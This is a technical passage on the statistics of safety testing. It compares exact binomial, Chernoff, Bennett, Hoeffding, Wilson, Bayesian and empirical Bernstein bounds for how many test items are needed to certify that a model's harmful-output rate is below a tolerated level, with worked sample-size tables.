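False certification happens when the sample contains too few failures, so the relevant deviation is p − X, the expected score minus the observed one. This deviation is p for a harmless response and −(1 − p) for a harmful one. It never exceeds p, so when p equals the tolerated rate p0, the tester can set the cap b to p0 instead of 1.

Both caps are valid, but they give different sample sizes. For a clean run at the tolerated rate, t = p0 and s² = p0(1 − p0). With b = 1, the exponent in Bennett's inequality is

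n × p0(1 − p0) × h(1/(1 − p0)) ≈ n × p0 × h(1) = (2 ln 2 − 1) × np0 ≈ 0.386 np0.

With b = p0, the argument of h becomes p0/(1 − p0), which is very small. For small u, h(u) is about u²/2, so the exponent is

n × ((1 − p0)/p0) × h(p0/(1 − p0)) ≈ 0.5 np0.

The exact exponent is about np0, so Bennett's inequality requires about 2.6 times as many items as the exact calculation if the cap is 1, and about twice as many if the cap is p0. For a clean run of 2,995 items, the true chance of false certification is 5 percent, but Bennett's inequality guarantees only that it is below 31 percent with a cap of 1, or below 22 percent with a cap of p0.

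The figure of 0.386 is the right exponent for a different event, in which a Poisson count with mean np0 reaches twice its mean. A cap of 1 allows for rare, large jumps in the direction of the deviation. Harmful outputs make the failure count jump upwards, but each harmless response moves it only a tiny amount below its expected value, so a shortfall of np0 is much less likely than an excess of the same size.

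With a cap of p0, the worst-case Poisson distribution has very many tiny jumps, about three million for a test of 2,995 items, so it is almost normal. That is why the exponent of 0.5 np0 matches the one behind the Wilson interval at strict error allowances.

The choice of cap matters less when the test allows failures and the margin is narrower. Suppose the tester passes the model if the observed rate is at most half the tolerated rate, so c = 0.5. The exponent is then about 0.108 np0 with a cap of 1 and 0.125 np0 with a cap of p0, compared with 0.153 np0 for the best exponential bound. The best exponent is now 1.4 times the exponent with a cap of 1, down from 2.6 times.

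Li and colleagues face a similar choice of cap. Each of their per-task differences lies between −1 and 1, so a cap of 2 is always safe, but they use 1. Their argument also works for failure rates. A certificate that the agent has improved by at least some amount can be wrong only if the true improvement, ν, is smaller than that amount. No task can exceed the mean by more than 1 − ν, so a lower ν raises the cap, but it also raises the deviation needed to produce a false certificate. They checked numerically that the second effect outweighs the first in the cases they report, so the worst case is a ν equal to the certified amount. As long as that amount is not negative, the cap is at most 1. With 100 tasks, a cap of 1 gives a one-sided margin of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for a cap of 2 and 24.5 for Hoeffding's inequality.

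### The Chernoff bound

Bennett's inequality holds for every distribution with the stated cap and variance. A yes/no score has one particular distribution, and a tester who uses it directly can skip the approximation of the moment generating function. With failures scored as 1, the expected value of e^(−λX) for a single item is exactly 1 − p + p × e^(−λ). A clean run is the event that the sum of the scores is zero, in which case e^(−λ × sum) equals 1. Markov's inequality then gives

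Pr(clean run) ≤ (1 − p + p × e^(−λ))^n

for every positive λ. As λ grows, e^(−λ) shrinks to nothing and the limit becomes (1 − p)^n. This is the exact probability, so nothing is lost at all.

The same steps show where Bennett's formula loses a factor of two. With b = p0, its best λ is about 1. At that λ, the exact moment generating function already gives an exponent of 0.63 np0, compared with Bennett's 0.5 np0. Raising λ further would bring the exact exponent up toward np0, but Bennett's bound on the moment generating function grows so quickly that a larger λ makes his result worse.

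When some trials fail, the best λ is finite. Choosing it gives the *Chernoff bound* in relative-entropy form. The probability that the observed rate is x or lower, for x below p, is at most

exp(−n × d(x, p)), where d(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

The *relative entropy* d(x, p) measures how far a yes/no distribution with rate x is from one with rate p. At x = 0 its first term vanishes, leaving ln(1/(1 − p)), so the bound e^(−n·d(x, p)) is again (1 − p)^n. *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) credits this form to both Chernoff's 1952 paper and Hoeffding's 1963 paper, and weakens it to get the familiar e^(−2nt²). The commonly quoted version of Hoeffding's inequality is thus a simplification of a bound that handles rare failures well.

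The Chernoff bound also covers fractional scores, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1. The curve e^(−λx) bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. For any such score X with mean p, the expected value of e^(−λX) is therefore at most 1 − p + p × e^(−λ), which is its value for a yes/no score with the same mean.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, use this bound in a proposed test of whether an AI system understands a subject. The system must score well on average and almost never give a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores zero. In one example they tolerate a ridiculous-answer rate of 0.052 percent. After 1,000 randomly drawn questions with no ridiculous answers, the upper bound is 0.299 percent, which is too high. After 10,000 it is 0.030 percent, and the system meets the requirement. They say that Hoeffding's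 inequality would take more than ten million questions, but their formula leaves out a factor of 2, and the standard inequality gives about 5.5 million. If no answer is ridiculous, the exact number of questions required is 5,760.

The Chernoff bound is no longer exact once the record contains failures. For three ridiculous answers in 1,000, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's upper bound is 0.94 percent, and the exact binomial bound is 0.77 percent. The gap comes from Markov's inequality. Fan, Grama and Liu (2011), in *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales*, list several later results that close part of the gap by adding a missing factor of order σ/(t√n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single score.

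Bennett also proved a sharper limit on the moment generating function, as Fan and colleagues describe. The deviations are first rescaled so that the cap is 1 and the variance is σ². The proof then uses a parabola that meets the curve e^(λy) at the cap, is tangent to it at y = −σ² and lies above it everywhere else below the cap. The expected value of a parabola depends only on the mean and variance, so the limit needs no further information. The limit is exact for a distribution whose only values are the cap and −σ².

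For a yes/no score, the shortfall p − X has exactly that two-valued distribution. After dividing by p, a harmless response has the value 1, which is the cap, and a harmful one has the value −(1 − p)/p, which is minus the rescaled variance. Hoeffding kept the sharper limit for the rest of the proof, and the resulting inequality gives (1 − p)^n, the exact probability of a clean run. The tester's choice of cap and variance was therefore sufficient, and the factor of two comes entirely from the simpler limit used to derive the usual formula.

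### Items with different failure rates

Many evaluations use fixed quotas, such as 1,000 items on weapons and 1,000 on self-harm. The scores then have different distributions, and p is the average failure rate across the items. *The triangle-free process* (2008) states Hoeffding's relative-entropy bound with the average of the separate means in place of a common mean.

If item i fails with probability p_i, the chance of a clean run, meaning no failures, is the product of the factors (1 − p_i). For a given average rate, that product is largest when all the rates are equal. If 30 of 3,000 items each fail 10 percent of the time and the rest never fail, the average rate is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a clean run is 4.2 percent, compared with 5.0 percent if every item had the average rate. The bound applies only to the mix of items that the quotas produce.

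Unequal rates complicate the choice of cap in Bennett's inequality. The shortfall on item i can be as large as p_i, so b has to be at least the largest individual rate, which is 0.1 in this example but is usually unknown to the tester. Wellner's version of the theorem avoids this problem by capping the score itself, before subtracting the mean, and using the average squared score in place of the variance. If each failure counts as −1 and each harmless response as 0, no score is above zero, so the cap can be as close to zero as the tester likes. In the limit, the probability of a clean run is at most e^(−np/2), with the same exponent as before, whatever the individual rates.

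### Does the tester need to know the variance?

Bennett's inequality requires the variance, but the variance of a yes/no score is p(1 − p), and p is the unknown rate that the test is supposed to bound. Maurer and Pontil make the general point that the inequality depends on a variance nobody can observe.

The tester can certify a model without knowing its actual variance. The guarantee limits how often a model would pass if its true failure rate were at or above the tolerated rate, p0. At exactly p0, the variance is p0(1 − p0), which the tester knows because the requirement specifies p0. A model with a lower true rate has a different variance, but passing it is correct, so there is no false certification to bound.

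The 5 percent limit at p0 also covers models with higher failure rates, even though their variance can be far larger than the 0.000999 used in the calculation, such as 0.25 for a model that fails half the time. To see why, we can assign each trial a random number between 0 and 1 and count the trial as a failure if the number is below p. Raising p can turn harmless trials into failures but never the reverse, so the probability of seeing at most k failures falls as p rises.

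The reasoning becomes circular if the tester calculates the variance from the failure rate they hope the model has. The same mistake gave only 334 items under the normal approximation. With a hoped-for rate of 1 in 10,000, a deviation of 0.001 and a cap of 1, Bennett's formula requires only 1,830 items, and a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would pass 16 percent of the time. The inequality still holds, but the tester has applied it only to models that already have the low rate.

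A tester who wants an upper confidence bound can avoid the problem by calculating the variance from each candidate failure rate, as the Wilson interval does, but using Bennett's guaranteed limit instead of the normal approximation.

When scores can be fractions, their mean p no longer determines the variance, but it still limits it. A score between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average squared score is at most p and the variance is at most p(1 − p). The tester can use this upper limit as the variance in Bennett's inequality. If most of the scores are small and similar, the limit may be much larger than the true variance, and a bound that estimates the variance from the data may be tighter.

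The objection is much stronger when two systems are compared. The difference between their success rates can be zero because they give identical results on every task, or because they succeed on different tasks equally often. The variance is zero in the first case and large in the second, so fixing the difference at a boundary value does not determine the variance. Li and colleagues took their variance limit of 0.025 from 24,600 measured differences on the tasks they used to accept or reject new lessons, then assumed that the same limit holds on the evaluation tasks. They state that their certificates are conditional on that assumption. If the variance were 0.05, the margin with 100 tasks would be 6.4 percentage points instead of 4.8.

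## Which method needs the fewest items when failures are near zero?

Suppose a tester scores independent items as harmful or harmless, sees no failures, and wants a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate that is no higher than the tolerated rate. The table shows how many items each method requires. The last column shows the true probability that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce no failures on the number of items each method requires for that rate.

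| Method | Tolerated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | True chance of false certification at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 191 | 1,920 | 19,207 | 14.6% |
| Wilson (normal approximation) | 268 | 2,703 | 27,053 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 298 | 2,994 | 29,955 | 5.001% |
| Exact binomial, Chernoff | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 4.996% |
| Bennett, cap p0 | 596 | 5,988 | 59,911 | 0.25% |
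| Bennett, cap 1 | 770 | 7,749 | 77,545 | 0.04% |
| Bernstein, cap 1 | 793 | 7,983 | 79,881 | 0.03% |
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | 1,497,867 | 149,786,614 | below 10^−650 |

The two Bayesian methods start from a standard prior distribution for the failure rate and require that, after the test, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the tolerated level.

No method that limits false certification to 5 percent can pass a model on fewer than 2,995 clean items. A model that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 completes 2,994 items without a failure slightly more than 5 percent of the time, so passing it on that record would exceed the limit. This follows from the binomial distribution alone, so a sharper inequality cannot lower this minimum. The methods in the first three rows need fewer items only because they do not guarantee the 5 percent limit, although the uniform prior falls short by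 only one item.

### Where the differences come from

The largest gap between methods arises because only Hoeffding's inequality ignores how small the variance is at the tolerated rate. It requires 50 times as many items as the exact method at a tolerated rate of 1 in 100, 500 times as many at 1 in 1,000 and 5,000 times as many at 1 in 10,000.

The differences among the other methods are much smaller and hardly change with the tolerated rate. Bernstein's simpler formula needs 3 percent more items than Bennett's with the same cap. Lowering Bennett's cap from 1 to p0 reduces the number of items by 23 percent. Bennett's method still needs twice as many items as the exact calculation because its proof uses a simplified bound on the moment generating function. Wilson's method requires 292 fewer items than the exact one because the normal approximation underestimates the probability of a run with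 no failures.

For independent yes/no scores, a tester has no reason to size a test with Bennett's inequality. It needs far fewer items than Hoeffding's, but the exact calculation needs fewer still, makes the same independence assumption and takes almost no computing time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham put the cost of human grading at $5 to $50 per item. At $10, a test with no failures costs about $30,000 with the exact method, $77,000 with Bennett's inequality and a cap of 1, and $15 million with Hoeffding's.

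A looser bound requires more items, which also makes a clean-run test more likely to reject a good model. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of a clean run with 2,995 items, 55 percent with 5,988 and 46 percent with 7,749.

Methods built for more general scores don't improve on the exact bound either. The bound in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) applies to averages of bounded scores and is never looser than Hoeffding's, but for yes/no scores it becomes the Clopper–Pearson bound. So does Gaffke's interval, which is for scores between 0 and 1. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) describes its one-sided form. The method draws random weights D0, D1, …, Dn uniformly from all sets of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each observed score by its own weight and adds the products to D0,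 which stands for one unseen score at the worst possible value. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of this total. When no item fails, the total is just D0, and its 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as the exact bound for zero failures.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) credits Vlassis and Thomas with proving that Gaffke's interval has guaranteed coverage. Others had proved this only for yes/no scores and a closely related kind. The new proof matters for graded harm scores, where the binomial formula does not apply.

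### A plan with 80 percent power

A tester who expects the model to be safe will also want it to have a good chance of passing. Suppose the tolerated rate p0 is 1 in 1,000, the expected true rate p1 is 1 in 10,000, and the tester wants 80 percent power.

The normal approximation gives a formula for this. The passing mark should lie 1.645 standard errors below p0, so that a model at p0 passes 5 percent of the time, and 0.842 standard errors above p1, so that a model at p1 passes 80 percent of the time. Setting the two marks equal and solving for n gives

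n = [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]².

With these rates, the two terms in the numerator are 0.05199 and 0.00842. Their sum divided by 0.0009 is 67.12, and squaring that gives 4,505 items.

At the tolerated rate, 4,505 items produce 4.505 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.121. The normal approximation sets the passing mark at 4.505 − 1.645 × 2.121 = 1.02 failures, so a model with one failure passes. A model at the tolerated rate then has a 6.1 percent chance of passing, which is more than the tester agreed to accept. The exact method allows no failures in 4,505 items, since allowing one requires 4,742. With that stricter rule, the power is only 64 percent.

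The exact plan starts from the number of allowed failures:

1. Allow no failures. The smallest valid test has 2,995 items, and its power is 0.9999^2,995, or 74 percent. This is too low, and adding items makes it lower.
2. Allow one failure. The smallest valid test has 4,742 items. The chance of no failures at the expected rate is 62.2 percent and the chance of exactly one is 29.5 percent, which gives 92 percent power.

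The second plan meets the 80 percent target, and no valid plan with fewer items does. Between 2,995 and 4,741 items, the exact test still allows no failures, so its power falls from 74 to 62 percent as items are added. At 4,742 items, its power jumps to 92 percent. A tester who can run only 4,000 items would therefore get more power by running 2,995.

The other guaranteed methods can produce valid plans too, but larger ones.

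| Plan | Items | Failures allowed | True chance of false certification | Power at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula, normal passing mark | 4,505 | 1 | 6.1% | 92% |
| Normal formula, exact passing mark | 4,505 | 0 | 1.1% | 64% |
| Exact | 4,742 | 1 | 5.0% | 92% |
| Chernoff | 5,742 | 1 | 2.2% | 89% |
| Bennett, cap p0 | 7,860 | 1 | 0.3% | 81% |
| Bennett, cap 1 | 11,097 | 2 | 0.1% | 90% |

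With one failure allowed, the Chernoff bound needs 1,000 more items than the exact calculation. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.9 million items.

The plan depends on a guess about the expected failure rate. If the model fails 1 time in 5,000, the power of the 4,742-item plan drops from 92 to 75 percent. Allowing two failures in 6,294 items would raise it to 87 percent. The guarantee against false certification depends only on the tolerated rate, so a wrong guess does not affect it. The developer therefore bears most of the risk of guessing too optimistically.

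### A survey from model checking

Researchers in *statistical model checking* face the same choice of bound when they simulate a system many times at random to estimate the probability that it reaches some state, such as a crash. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys the available methods and requires each to have the stated coverage at every possible true probability. This rules out the Wald, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals. The paper keeps Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper–Pearson interval and a version of Wilson's interval with a *continuity correction*, which widens the interval because counts are whole numbers.

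The corrected Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both needed fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality in all the comparisons. Corrected Wilson did best when the observed rate was near one half, while Clopper–Pearson tended to give narrower intervals near 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson also does better in the running example. With the whole error allowance on the upper side, it needs 2,995 clean items to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and corrected Wilson needs 3,635. Wilson needs fewer items than Clopper–Pearson only without the correction.

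*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, no longer treats the corrected Wilson interval as guaranteed, because its coverage can fall short at high confidence levels when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. It recommends Clopper–Pearson instead. To estimate a probability to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 samples, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality.

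Budde and colleagues also checked which methods existing tools use by default. Of eight tools that can analyse a fixed number of simulations, five used a method with guaranteed coverage, but three of those used the yes/no version of Hoeffding's inequality. Of ten tools that choose the number of simulations to reach a desired precision, only two used a method with guaranteed coverage, and both used Hoeffding's inequality.

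The savings in these papers are modest compared with those possible in rare-failure testing. In the benchmark models that Meggendorfer and colleagues tested, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper–Pearson cut the required samples by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4. They planned for the worst case, a probability of one half, where the variance is 0.25, as Hoeffding's inequality assumes, so the assumption adds relatively few samples. For a run with no failures and a tolerated failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same change cuts the requirement by a factor of 500.

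This difference also explains their conclusion about Bennett's inequality. It requires the variance, which they don't know because the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they use the largest possible value, 1/4. With that value, they find that Bennett's inequality gives wider intervals than Hoeffding's unless the error allowance is about 0.69 or more, far above the levels normally used.

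The conclusion is right, but the exception is unnecessary and comes from an algebra error that leaves out the number of trials. With a variance of 1/4 and a cap of 1, Bennett's exponent is (n/4) × h(4t). Since h(u) is never more than u²/2, this is at most 2nt², which is Hoeffding's exponent. Bennett's inequality with the worst-case variance is therefore no better than Hoeffding's at any error allowance. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 after a run with no failures, it needs about 2,000 more items than Hoeffding's 1.5 million.

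The survey's recommendation of the exact method also applies to certification, but its objection to Bennett's inequality does not, because the tolerated rate fixes the variance in that setting.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for evaluating language models and call the exact interval too conservative in practice. The two groups mean different things by a 95 percent interval. Budde and colleagues want at least 95 percent coverage at every true rate. Bowyer and colleagues measure average coverage over a range of true rates, so an interval can cover less than 95 percent at some rates if it covers more at others.

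Thulin sets out the case for each in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Supporters of average coverage argue that the lowest coverage often occurs at extreme rates that nobody cares about, and that requiring 95 percent there makes the interval needlessly wide at all other rates. They also point out that other widely used methods, including the bootstrap, reach their stated confidence only approximately. Even a guaranteed minimum is approximate if the statistical model is an approximation.

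Supporters of guaranteed coverage reply that overconfidence is worse than excess caution. Thulin adds that yes/no data are unusual because we can often be sure the binomial distribution is correct, in which case we have less excuse for using an approximation.

When failures are rare, the first argument for average coverage becomes an argument against using it, because the tester wants to know about the extreme rates that the argument dismisses. Thulin makes this exception too, and reports how far coverage can drop. With 250 trials and true rates between 1 and 99 percent, the lowest coverage of a nominal 95 percent interval is about 88 percent for the Jeffreys method and 93 percent for Wilson. With 2,000 trials, the lowest coverage is still below 94 percent for both methods.

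Coverage averaged evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1 barely reflects errors near zero. Rates below 1 in 1,000 make up a thousandth of that range, so a method that was always wrong there would lose only 0.1 percentage points of average coverage. Averaging over plausible rates for a well-tested model would be more informative, but the result would depend on which rates the tester considered plausible.

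Raising an approximate interval's nominal confidence level above 95 percent can also make its lowest coverage high enough, but this doesn't save any items. In one of Thulin's examples, a Jeffreys interval adjusted this way needs 186 more observations than the exact interval to reach the same expected width.

How many more items the exact method needs than Wilson's depends on the goal. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 after a run with no failures, it needs 11 percent more. The gap is much larger for estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 40 percent of its value. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* reports that this takes about 34,000 trials with the exact interval and 25,000 with Wilson's.

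Most of that gap seems to come from how the paper measures precision. An exact interval for a rare event extends further above the estimate than below it. With 34 failures in 34,000 trials, its upper limit is 40 percent above the observed rate. The figure of 25,000 trials for the Wilson interval is based on half the interval's total width being 40 percent of the observed rate. By that measure, the exact interval needs about 27,000 trials, 8 percent more than the Wilson interval.

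The complaint that exact intervals are too conservative also applies mostly to two-sided intervals. For an upper bound alone, the exact method is almost identical to one of the Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

### How much the prior matters

Bayesian analyses of failure rates usually use a *beta distribution*, which covers values between 0 and 1, as the prior. Its two parameters, a and b, act like counts of failures and harmless responses that the tester has already seen. After k failures in n items, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) distribution, and the upper bound is its 95th percentile.

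The *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n items with no failures, its upper bound p solves (1 − p)^(n + 1) = 0.05, which is the exact method's equation for n + 1 items. More generally, the uniform-prior bound from n items equals the exact bound from n + 1 items with the same number of failures. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) states that the exact upper limit is itself the Bayesian limit for a Beta(1, 0) prior. That prior is "improper" (its total probability is infinite), but it gives a usable result once the test includes at least one harmless response.

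So for an upper bound, the numbers of items required by the exact method and the uniform prior differ by only one. If the true rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the one-sided Bayesian bound covers it exactly 95 percent of the time. With 3,000 items, the exact bound covers it about 95.3 percent of the time, so it is hardly overcautious even when judged by average coverage.

The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), is another common default. It gives extra weight to failure rates near 0 and near 1, and statisticians often describe it as uninformative. Before any testing, it assigns a probability of 2.0 percent to rates below 1 in 1,000, whereas the uniform prior assigns 0.1 percent. This difference reduces the number of clean items needed from 2,994 to 1,920. A model that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass all 1,920 items 14.6 percent of the time.

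Two priors that are both meant to assume almost nothing thus give required item counts that differ by more than a thousand. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data contained many failures. When a test finds none, the data can't distinguish between very low rates, so the shape of the prior near zero has a large effect on the bound.

A prior that puts more weight on low failure rates reduces the number of items needed. With a Beta(1, b) prior, each unit of b counts as one clean item, so Beta(1, 1,000) leaves 1,995 items to run. Beta(1, 2,995) already puts 95 percent of its probability below 1 in 1,000, so the model passes without any testing. Such a prior might be reasonable if it came from earlier tests of a nearly identical model, but the tester would have to justify it.

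### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses prior knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) developed a version for autonomous vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 90 percent sure that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the lowest probability, given the test results, that the vehicle meets the safety requirement, and reports that probability.

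When there are no failures, the worst prior has a simple form. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at or below the goal, ε. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that the belief permits, and puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the tolerated rate, where a dangerous model is most likely to pass undetected. After n clean items, the probability that the model meets the requirement is

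θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n].

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p0)].

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the American road-death rate, with an engineering goal of making autonomous cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

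In the running example, with an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000 and a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, the same formula requires 830 clean items if the tester has 90 percent prior confidence that the model meets the goal. It requires 3,270 at 50 percent confidence and 5,710 at 10 percent. The method needs fewer items than the exact one only if the tester is at least 56 percent sure, before the test, that the model is ten times safer than required.

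The method is conservative about the details of the prior, but it assumes that the stated confidence is correct. A model that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 44 percent chance of completing 830 items without a failure. The conclusion is still sound if the 90 percent figure is justified, because few such models then reach the test, but the test offers little protection if a developer has merely asserted that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on separate evidence, such as formal verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. A tester of a language model would need comparably strong evidence from outside the test.

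A clean record, however long, also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. The assessor's belief allows the true rate to be exactly at the goal, and the worst-case prior always puts the probability there.

The advantage can disappear after a single failure. The assessor must also state a lowest credible failure rate, and the worst-case prior can put the optimistic 90 percent of its probability at that rate, where a failure is least likely. If the lowest credible rate is 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement in the running example from 830 items to about 7,660, compared with 4,742 for an exact test planned to allow one failure. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths. After one death, their method with 90 percent prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while the classical calculation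 requires 243 million.

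## When is a variance-based bound worth using?

When each item is scored yes or no, Bennett's inequality requires more items than the exact binomial calculation, but some evaluations produce other scores. If a developer measures how much an update changed a model's failure rate, the change on each item can be −1, 0 or 1. A grader may rate harm on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester may oversample risky items and then give each of them less weight. The binomial distribution doesn't describe any of these scores, and their variance strongly affects how many items the tester needs.

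### Comparing an updated model with its predecessor

Software teams often run automatic tests whenever the code changes, a practice called continuous integration. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a system that does the same for machine-learning models. The user sets a condition, a margin of error and an error allowance, and the system calculates how many labelled test items are needed. For example, the condition might require the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one and to differ from it on at most 10 percent of predictions.

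Both models run on the same items. An item scores 1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the difference in accuracy. The squared score is 1 only on items where the two models give different predictions. If they differ on at most a share d of the items, the average squared score is at most d, and so is the variance. No score exceeds 1, so Bennett's inequality applies with a cap of 1 and d in place of the variance:

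n = ln(1/delta) / (d × h(t/d)),

where t is the margin of error. The range of the scores is now 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives n = 2 ln(1/delta)/t². The table shows both for a margin of one percentage point and a one-sided error allowance of 5 percent.

| Largest share of items on which the models differ | Items, Bennett | Items, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60,115 | 59,915 |
| 25% | 15,178 | 59,915 |
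| 10% | 6,188 | 59,915 |
| 2% | 1,385 | 59,915 |

When the margin t is small compared with d, Bennett's formula requires about 2d × ln(1/delta)/t² items, which is roughly d times Hoeffding's requirement. If the models may differ on every item, Bennett's formula has no advantage.

Renggli and colleagues use a much stricter error allowance of 0.01 percent, spread over 32 successive updates, or about a month of daily changes. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 267,385 labels for a margin of one percentage point. Bennett's inequality, with a 10 percent limit on changed predictions, requires about 29,000, or 67,000 if the developers see each result before they submit the next model. In their experience, many users can manage 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month, which two to four engineers can produce in a day at two seconds per label.

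The system first tests the 10 percent limit by running both models on unlabelled items and counting how often their predictions differ, which requires no human work. If they differ too often, the update fails. Otherwise the system compares their accuracy, using the variance limit it has just checked. Each stage gets half the error allowance, so the final guarantee also covers the risk that the variance limit is wrong.

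Checking predictions first saves labels in another way. An item on which the models agree adds zero to the difference whatever the right answer is, so people need to label only the items on which the models disagree. For a single update, this reduces the number of labels to 2,188, which takes about three hours at five seconds each.

Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight versions of a model that a team had entered in a competition to classify emotions in text. Successive versions differed on at most 10 percent of predictions. For a margin of two points, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labelled items, but with the variance limit, the 5,509 that the organisers had published were enough.

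A safety tester can use the same formula if d is the share of items on which the grader's verdicts on the two models differ. Suppose both models give harmful output to about 1 prompt in 1,000, so that the verdicts differ on at most 2 in 1,000. With Bennett's inequality, the tester then needs 13,844 prompts to estimate the change in the rate to within 1 in 1,000, compared with about 6 million with Hoeffding's. Most of the reduction in labelling disappears, however, because two chatbots almost never give identical answers, as two classifiers often do, so the grader has to read both.

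A tester who only wants to show that an update hasn't made a model much worse can use the exact binomial bound. A prompt is newly harmful if the updated model's response is harmful and the old model's isn't. The increase in the harmful-output rate is the rate of newly harmful prompts minus the rate of newly harmless ones, so it can't exceed the rate of newly harmful prompts. Each prompt either is newly harmful or isn't, so the binomial bound applies, and 2,995 prompts with no newly harmful ones show that the harmful-output rate has risen by less than 1 in 1,000. This works well when updates change few verdicts. If an update creates many new failures and removes as many old ones, the bound on new failures is far above the true change, and the tester needs a method that counts both.

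Yes/no methods don't fit the coding agent that Li and colleagues evaluated, because it attempts each task three times with each version of its written lessons. The difference in success rate between two versions on a single task is therefore a multiple of one third. On 100 tasks, a measured gain of 17.2 percentage points is enough to certify a true gain of at least 12.4. Li and colleagues also compared agents that tested each new lesson before keeping it with agents that kept every lesson. Over four sets of 100 tasks, a measured advantage of 8.0 points is enough to certify a true advantage of at least 5.0.

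Those certificates assume a variance of at most 0.025 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, and the procedure tests neither limit, whereas ease.ml/ci would. Li and colleagues also give a formula that predicts the variance from how inconsistently the agent solves each task before it has learned anything. With their data and no allowance for error in its assumptions, the formula gives 0.115. That would widen the margin on 100 tasks from 4.8 to 9.2 points and reduce the certified gain from 12.4 to 8.0 points, so about a third of the certified gain depends on which variance limit the reader accepts.

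### Graded harm scores

When a grader rates each response between 0 and 1, the tester may have no variance limit to start from, apart from the p(1 − p) that applies to every such score with mean p. Maurer and Pontil replace the unknown variance with one calculated from the sample. Let X̄ be the average score and V the sample variance, meaning the sum of squared deviations from the average divided by n − 1. Their *empirical Bernstein bound* states that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the true mean is at most

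X̄ + √(2V × ln(2/delta)/n) + 7 ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof combines two bounds, each with half of the error allowance. The first is a Bernstein-type bound on the mean that uses the true variance. Under the second, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2 ln(2/delta)/(n − 1)). Substituting the second into the first produces the last term of the formula. Six sevenths of that term comes from the uncertainty about the standard deviation.

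If every score is zero, the sample variance is zero and only the last term is left. At 95 percent confidence, that term equals 8.6/(n − 1), so the tester needs 8,609 items to show that the average harm score is below 0.001. The Chernoff bound, which also covers fractional scores, needs 2,995. Estimating the variance from the data nearly triples the number of items required and brings it above the 7,749 that Bennett's inequality needs with a cap of 1.

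The empirical Bernstein bound does much better when scores cluster around a value well above zero. Suppose a grader's harm ratings average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer wants to show that the true average is below 0.32. The empirical Bernstein bound needs 598 items, while the Chernoff bound needs 3,223 because it must also hold when the scores are a mixture of zeros and ones.

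A variance-based bound helps much less when the average score is near zero, because the scores can't vary much. If the tolerated average is 0.001 and every response scores exactly 0.0005, the variance is zero, which is the best case for the empirical Bernstein bound. That bound still needs 17,216 items, compared with 19,510 for the Chernoff bound. If the harm comes from rare responses that score 1, the variance is almost as large as the mean and the advantage disappears.

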